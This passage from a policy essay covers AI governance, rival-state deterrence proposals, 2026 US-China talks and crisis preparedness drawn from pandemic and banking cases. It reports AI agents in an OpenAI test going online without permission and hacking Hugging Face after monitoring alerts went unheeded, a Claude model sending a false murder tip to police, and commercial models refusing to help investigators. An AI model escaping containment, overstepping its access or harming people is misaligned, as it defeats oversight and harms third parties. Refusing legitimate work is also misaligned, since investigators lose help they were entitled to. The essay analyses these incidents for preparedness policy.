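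Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the technical methods need years of research, but physical inspections could often replace them if governments wanted an agreement soon. Interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers would also help. The larger obstacle is access. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, argues that China cannot accept outsiders examining its confidential models and training, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry.

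### Restraint between rivals

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr makes a proposal that requires less access. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, reaching some fields well before others. If he is right, there will be no single moment when one country can dominate the rest. He worries more about a growing series of separate dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen or AI agents causing unintended damage.

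Under his plan, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also avoid using new capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. The two governments could work together against dangers they both fear. Meanwhile, the United States would gather as much intelligence as it could on foreign AI, keep investing so that it never fell far behind, and make its society harder to disrupt.

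Mazarr accepts that promises alone cannot do much between governments that trust each other so little. In the earlier bargaining example, the declining state kept the peace when it expected only a mild fall in its power. Staying roughly level keeps any fall mild, so parity probably matters more to his plan than the promises do. But Beijing could see heavy American investment as an attempt to win the race, and close surveillance of its data centres as a way of choosing targets.

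The plan depends on progress being gradual. METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace. This does not refute Mazarr, since faster progress can still come in many steps, but a rival would have less time to match each one. He concedes that leaders might think differently if a single threshold made them expect strategic defeat. In that case he relies on resilience to absorb some of the shock.

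### A cartel for military AI

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that states can limit AI itself. They place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian AI look alike and both are used throughout a country's economy and defences. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about the host country's army, but an inspector with enough access to verify an AI model might learn how the country's weapons work and what its companies know.

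States could reduce the danger by making weapons that use AI easy to recognise. Without such an effort, AI is likely to make weapons harder to tell apart from civilian equipment, which would worsen the security dilemma. For example, a warship no longer needs cabins or life support if AI can sail it, so a state could fit missiles to a cargo ship that looked like any other.

Governments have made weapons easier to recognise before, though for other reasons. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack. Space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel, so outsiders could tell the two apart.

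Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel for AI. Members would put a cryptographic watermark in military AI systems, or run them on special chips and separate networks. They could also require military AI to reach decisions by steps that people can follow. Members would audit one another and refuse to share military AI with countries that ignored the rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, works in a similar way.

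Companies might join for commercial reasons. Armed forces are large customers and could choose to buy only from firms that met the standard. American chemical companies supported the treaty against chemical weapons partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year in sales.

The watermark is the weakest part of the idea. It would show that a marked system was military, but an unmarked one could be either civilian or a hidden weapon. Satellites couldn't spot hidden military software the way they can spot a missile silo, so the cartel would still need the kind of audits that the "dead zone" makes so difficult.

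Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel could work only if a member that cheated gained little and could not hide its advantage for long. They expect the major powers to reach milestones at about the same time, and commercial publicity to reveal most breakthroughs. Anthropic's unreleased models and redacted evidence give some reason to doubt that publicity would reveal so much. The cartel would also do little about a pathogen designed with civilian AI, or a commercial system that escaped control. Outsiders might regard it as a form of domination, because its members would impose stricter rules on everyone else than on themselves.

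### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence instead of agreement. In their view, a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. States would therefore sabotage a rival's attempt to build it, by secretly corrupting a training run or, at the extreme, by destroying data centres. If every government expected this, none would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and combine it with limits on the spread of chips and continued competition.

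The idea has an advantage over the other three because it needs neither a treaty nor much trust. It also accounts for the reason a declining state might attack anyway. But Mazarr thinks the idea would make war more likely.

A state would first have to detect the bid. Suppose a rival makes a real attempt in one year out of twenty, and intelligence agencies notice 90% of real attempts but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. About two-thirds of their alarms would then be false. A government that struck at every alarm would usually be attacking ordinary research. But if it waited for certainty, the rival might reach superintelligence first and might then be able to block the attack.

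It is also unclear what should count as a bid. Rivals could agree on a red line in advance, such as AI doing AI research without people, but a crossing could be hard to detect. METR suspected that Anthropic had passed a similar threshold without recognising it, and a foreign intelligence service would know far less than either. Karl Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a precise red line makes a threat more credible but also shows a rival how close it can safely come. Leaders also often fail to carry out such threats.

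Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Smaller covert attacks are easier to deny, but they may only delay the rival's work, and the victim could retaliate against the wrong country. During a crisis, each government would watch the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough, and misreading them could start a war.

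Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, but sabotage deters only if a first strike would work, so data centres have to stay vulnerable. The spare and hardened sites that Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller all favour would make an attack less tempting but also weaken the threat of sabotage.

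### The diplomacy of 2026

Washington and Beijing have not jointly adopted any of the four proposals, though both governments have begun to talk about AI. The UN General Assembly took up the subject in September 2026. According to Aguirre's institute, a UN-backed scientific panel warned on 21 September that safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The same day, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common standards for testing models and fuller disclosure of incidents.

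Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington that week. Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Both governments still announced in written statements that they would hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one uses "AI".

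The texts do not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the AI dialogue had started, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported.

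Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions of the agreement, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and another that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

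No written statement released after the talks included Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in control of military AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included that agreement in its written account of the meeting.

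The two countries kept competing during the talks. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

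So far the two governments have agreed to talk but have not set any verifiable limits on AI. The incident channel is still useful because it resembles the private line to Beijing that players in the Robot Insurgency exercises wanted.

### Drafting an agreement before the crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues do not expect better summits to end the deadlock. They argue that binding rules may become possible only after a crisis makes inaction too harmful, as happened in other fields. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to tougher requirements for banks. The hotline that followed the Cuban missile crisis fits this pattern.

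Governments might have only a short time to act after such a shock, so Wilkinson and colleagues want them to draft treaties beforehand, in separate parts that negotiators could adopt as needed. The drafts would include red lines for unacceptable risks. Governments would also decide in advance what triggers emergency powers, give their AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis, and develop the technical means to shut a model down. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that without this preparation, a crisis may produce bad rules.

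Most of these examples are crises that led to agreement. The disjointed response to COVID-19, which Wilkinson and colleagues include as a warning, shows that a disaster can also leave countries divided. The Baruch Plan is harder to reconcile with their argument. Negotiators took it up ten months after Hiroshima, when nobody could doubt what the bomb did, and they still could not agree on who should give up what first.

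A crisis might also make cooperation harder if nobody knew who had caused it, as in Robot Insurgency. A draft treaty would therefore be more useful if it set out how the two countries would investigate an incident together. The tools for verifying compliance also have to be ready in time. Diplomats can finish a treaty's text in weeks, but Scher and Thiergart expect many of these tools to take years to develop.

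## Whether governments have prepared for what they did not foresee

Drafting a treaty before a crisis means preparing for an event whose details nobody knows. Governments already plan for pandemics, bank failures and attacks without knowing the details, and some of these have since happened in ways the plans did not cover. Those cases can help test the planning methods.

### The wrong pandemic

From 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, British officials ranked an influenza pandemic as the most serious civil emergency the country could face. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his first-day briefing put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. Its reasonable worst case, the worst outcome that planners find plausible, was 750,000 deaths. A 3% yearly chance comes to about 26% over a decade. This forecast holds up well, since a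 pandemic came within two years.

In *Module 1 report*, the first findings of the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, its chair Baroness Hallett (2024) concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The 2019 risk assessment had two scenarios for human disease: an influenza pandemic that made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people, and a new disease that made 2,000 people ill and killed 200. Officials based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that spread in 2002 and 2003, and assumed that contact tracing would control the new disease. They had no scenario in which a virus other than influenza caused a pandemic.

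British planners assumed that an influenza pandemic would make huge numbers of people ill whatever the government did. They planned to cope with the illness and deaths, and gave little thought to stopping the spread. Britain therefore had no system of testing and contact tracing that it could expand. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. Risk assessors had also not examined how a lockdown would affect the economy, which shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown.

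Officials had also rehearsed for something closer to Covid-19. In Exercise Alice, in 2016, they simulated an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and afterwards asked for more work on quarantine and on tracing patients' contacts. Hallett found that governments had not learned enough from such exercises.

Several witnesses told Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that the pandemic was a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. She disagreed, because SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. That is easier to say in hindsight, and she accepts that experts across the Western world rated influenza the greatest threat. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit that produced the government's risk assessments, said it was unreasonable to plan for everything and that her unit did not have the capacity for several pandemic scenarios.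 Hammond's approach was to build capabilities and adapt them quickly when something happened.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI. The approach failed in Britain's pandemic planning because officials considered too few scenarios when deciding which capabilities they needed. The influenza plan did not call for mass contact tracing, so in 2020 Britain had few tracing capabilities to adapt.

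Planners can cover more threats with a short list if they group the threats by how they spread. In *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office says pandemic planning now includes all five routes by which diseases spread: through the air, by touch, in food and water, through blood or sex, and by insects and other animals. A planner can prepare for each route without guessing which virus will spread that way.

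The UK government also held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, and published a new pandemic strategy in March 2026. In June it told Parliament that its crisis manual now spells out the Cabinet Office's leading role in the most serious emergencies (Parallel Parliament, 2026). It has also written a central plan for each catastrophic risk, with rough thresholds for when the Cabinet Office should take over. The officials in the FlowGPT exercises had no such threshold.

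The UK government has been slower to stop relying on single scenarios. In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended using several scenarios for each risk, but the Cabinet Office does not expect to apply the results of its own review until 2027. In Parallel Parliament's *UK Resilience Academy* (2026), a minister presents independent panels as the answer to one of Hallett's recommendations, but by July 2026 the Cabinet Office had run only a pilot. A UK parliamentary committee found it unclear which departments were responsible for which parts of national security. According to Defence Online (2026), the government is also revising its secret "War Books", plans for a national crisis last updated in 2004, and in 2027 will rehearse its response to covert and other hybrid attacks.

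### Scores and deaths

Outsiders had also thought Britain was ready. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019 by two American research groups and the Economist Intelligence Unit, scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and Britain second. Both countries then reported some of the highest death rates among rich countries in the first year of Covid-19.

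Najmul Haider and colleagues compared countries' scores with their reported deaths per million up to July 2020. Higher-scoring countries tended to report more deaths, not fewer, though the correlation was weak, at 0.31. When the researchers adjusted for the share of people aged 65 and over, the score had almost no predictive value.

Raw death counts are a poor test of preparation, because rich countries have older populations and record deaths more completely. Suppose a disease kills 1% of people over 65 and 0.05% of everyone else. A country where a fifth of the people are over 65 loses 0.24% of its population. A country where only 4% are over 65 loses 0.088%, and if it records only half the deaths, it reports 0.044%. The older country looks more than five times worse, even though people of the same age faced the same risk in both countries.

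Jorge Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both problems in 2023, using estimates of excess deaths in 183 countries during 2020 and 2021. With these corrections, countries with higher scores did somewhat better, and the result was unlikely to be due to chance. However, some of these researchers had helped to create the index, and the excess death figures for countries with poor records come from models.

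A large group of researchers writing in *The Lancet* in 2022 had also adjusted for age and under-counting, but in 177 countries they found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Infections were more closely linked to people's trust in one another. If that link was causal, raising trust everywhere to the level in Denmark would have cut infections by about 40%. The two studies measured different outcomes over different periods, which may explain part of the disagreement. The evidence supports at most a modest benefit from the kind of capacity the index counts. The index could not show whether leaders would use that capacity or whether people would follow their advice.

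### Banks in 2020

Banks were better prepared for Covid-19, although their regulators had not been planning for a pandemic. In 2009, during the financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve tested 19 large banks against a severe recession and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. These stress tests became regular, and new international rules required banks to hold more capital. By the end of 2019, the largest American banks had capital equal to about 12% of their risk-weighted assets, more than double the level of early 2009.

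In February 2020 the Federal Reserve published the hypothetical recession for that year's bank stress tests, in which unemployment rose to 10%. Actual unemployment reached almost 15% in April, and the big banks survived. Capital absorbs losses whatever their cause. A bank with $12 of capital for every $100 it has lent can lose $10 to a housing crash, a pandemic or a cyberattack and still pay its depositors.

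It is hard to say how much the rules helped, because governments also spent enormous sums. In March 2020 Congress passed an aid package worth about $2.2 trillion. It helped people and firms keep paying their debts, so many of the expected losses never came. In its 2021 review, the Basel Committee, which sets international bank rules, credited both the higher capital and the public support.

In June 2020 the Federal Reserve tried to separate the effect of banks' capital buffers from that of government aid by running harsher pandemic scenarios that left out the aid payments. In the worst scenario, the banks' average capital ratio fell from 12% to 7.7%. Most banks stayed well capitalised, but several came close to the minimum. The buffers would therefore probably have kept most large banks from failing without the aid, though this estimate comes from a model run by the regulator that had set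 the requirements. Money market funds, which take in savings much as banks do but hold no comparable capital, suffered a run in March 2020 until the Federal Reserve intervened. Because both kinds of institution faced the same shock, the contrast supports the capital rules.

The stress tests also had a weakness, because they concentrated on recessions in which interest rates fell. When rates rose sharply in 2022, the bonds that many banks owned lost value, and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed the following March. It had grown quickly and was not due for its first official stress test until 2024. Capital can absorb any kind of loss, but regulators still decide how much banks need by imagining particular losses.

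### How official lists screen out surprises

British officials use a classified risk assessment and a public version, the National Risk Register, to decide what to plan for. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a one in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. But the Cabinet Office gives the horizon as two to five years, and in the 2023 register officials used two years for deliberate attacks and five for accidents and natural hazards. An AI agent that breaks out of a test doesn't fit neatly into either group.

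The likelihood floor is a smaller obstacle to planning for AI than it sounds. A 10% chance of disaster over a century is about 1 in 1,000 a year, a hundred times the floor. But officials need a figure they can defend, which is difficult because estimates of AI risk vary enormously.

A short planning horizon does more harm. Suppose a danger cannot occur for three years and then has a 10% chance of occurring each year. The chance of it happening is zero over the next two years but 19% over the next five. Officials who looked only two years ahead would not notice it until two years before it could happen, too late for any defence that took three years to build.

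Officials also treat AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, a slow pressure on society, rather than as a possible cause of sudden emergencies. The 2026 register covers some emergencies that AI could cause or worsen, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure and interference in elections, but it offers less on the risk of an AI system escaping its makers' control.

Hallett and the Royal Academy of Engineering want officials to give likelihood less weight. They have a good case, but officials who ignored likelihood would run into the problem with Wald's rule, which is that anyone can add a worse future. Officials could consider a danger even if it seems unlikely, and use its likelihood to decide how much to spend on it.

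American planners had a different bias. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind their national list of emergency capabilities were about terrorism. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and, as in Britain, an influenza pandemic. The emphasis on terrorism is understandable, since the planners were working in the years after the September 11 attacks. But Mengesha and colleagues say the scenarios kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

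Hallett complained that British officials had listed dangers without connecting them to the skills, equipment and staff needed to deal with them. The government has tried to fix this mainly through its National Capabilities Assessment, which examines what the state could do in an emergency. The 2026 assessment covered 23 capabilities, and for the first time the government set up a separate team to look for weaknesses in it. A similar exercise for local emergency planners, on subjects from floods to cyberattacks, exposed gaps between local and national plans.

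The assessment still measures those capabilities against the government's own worst-case scenarios, so it does not specifically test preparedness for dangers those scenarios omit. Mengesha and colleagues call it the only current British route to preparing for a sudden AI crisis, but add that it lacks a set of AI scenarios and that no single body is responsible for working out what such a crisis would require. The results are internal, and the Cabinet Office says it is addressing "systemic findings" without saying what they are.

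### Two AI incidents

The AI incidents of 2026 were small compared with a pandemic, but companies and governments went through some of the same steps. In the most serious incident, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes what OpenAI knew beforehand, and most of the other details come from the two companies' own statements.

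| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents going online when they are not allowed to |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff on call let the test continue |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face detects the break-in and reports it to law enforcement |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
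| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |
| 10 September | A US senator opens an investigation |

Hugging Face had never dealt with an attacker of this kind, but its defences detected the intrusion because they look for any unusual activity. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI helped its staff do in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. The commercial AI models they tried first unexpectedly refused to examine the evidence, because the models' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to a model they could download and run themselves, and the company now advises others to have one ready. It has also changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

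OpenAI had earlier warnings but did not act on them in time, and it has since conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Its public statement came 24 days after the June alert. A rule, agreed beforehand, that a certain kind of alert stops the test until someone has explained it would have helped more than better detection. OpenAI (2026) describes changes that include tighter controls, which slow its research, and the withdrawal of the research model involved. The company also notified the owners of other accounts that its models had used, briefed its board's safety committee, brought in outside investigators and delayed the release of its Astra model. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted them to look.

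Governments mostly learned of the incident from the companies. By 23 July the White House was monitoring it, as Revell reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In August Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes the Senate investigation that Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened in September. The same day, Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to judge its models' safety, which suggests they did not have enough of it seven weeks after the company's announcement. It is also unclear what the government could do with such information. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found that existing law might not settle how to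 hold a company responsible for a hack by its AI agents.

The second incident did less damage and took longer to come to light. In July, during Anthropic's own evaluations and internal use, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, and the police had no way of knowing that an AI system had sent it by mistake. About two months passed before anyone detected the problem and reported it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October. Anthropic described this and other cases publicly on 9 October and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

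### Who has to report what

Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, Cal OES, normally within 15 days. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains how to send these reports confidentially. But the law counts a loss of control over a model as critical only if it kills or injures someone. The Hugging Face break-in killed or injured no one, though another clause, on models that deceive their developers, might cover some cases like it. Airlines and nuclear plants learn the most from near misses like these two incidents.

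The public will see little of what the companies send. CalMatters (2025) reports that people cannot get the contents through records requests, and that even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed. The emergency office will start publishing its own report on incidents in 2027.

Other fields have gone further than AI in preparing for emergencies. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to the international health rules, which require countries to quickly report outbreaks that could spread abroad, and to the standard scale that nuclear regulators use to communicate how severe an accident is. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would say in advance what they would do in a given scenario. An official could then see, before a crisis, that two companies were each relying on the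 other to act. Companies might file vague promises, so he suggests making them post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

Such a registry would have been useful in July only if it had included a scenario like the one that occurred. A general scenario would have been enough. It would have needed to cover who would stop a test, and whom they would call, if a model started using outside systems, but not to name Hugging Face or describe how the agents got out.

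### What a record of readiness would contain

The preparations that helped with unforeseen events did not depend on knowing the cause. Bank capital covered losses from a pandemic that no stress test had included, and Hugging Face's alarms detected an intruder that its staff could not identify. The British plan for influenza was little use against a different disease. These are only a few cases, and others might not fit the pattern as well.

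General preparation costs more than written plans because it requires spare capacity. Hallett found that British health and care services were running close to or beyond capacity in normal times. Spare beds and nurses would have helped in any epidemic, but they look wasteful in a good year, and ministers choose each year whether to pay for them. Banks, by contrast, must hold capital by law. A government that wanted to keep a reserve of staff, computing power or backup systems for AI emergencies might have to bind itself by law too.

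A government could show that it was ready by passing tests it had not seen in advance. Outsiders would write the scenarios, and officials would learn what the emergency was only when the exercise started. The published results would include the time from the first sign to the first decision and a list of what failed, with an update a year later on what had been fixed. Ten or so exercises would be too few for much confidence, because a government that failed one in four would still have about a 6% chance of passing ten in a row.

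Governments could add to the evidence by recording the same times for real near misses. For AI, the most convincing of these would be an incident that a public agency had the legal power to stop and detected before the company reported it.
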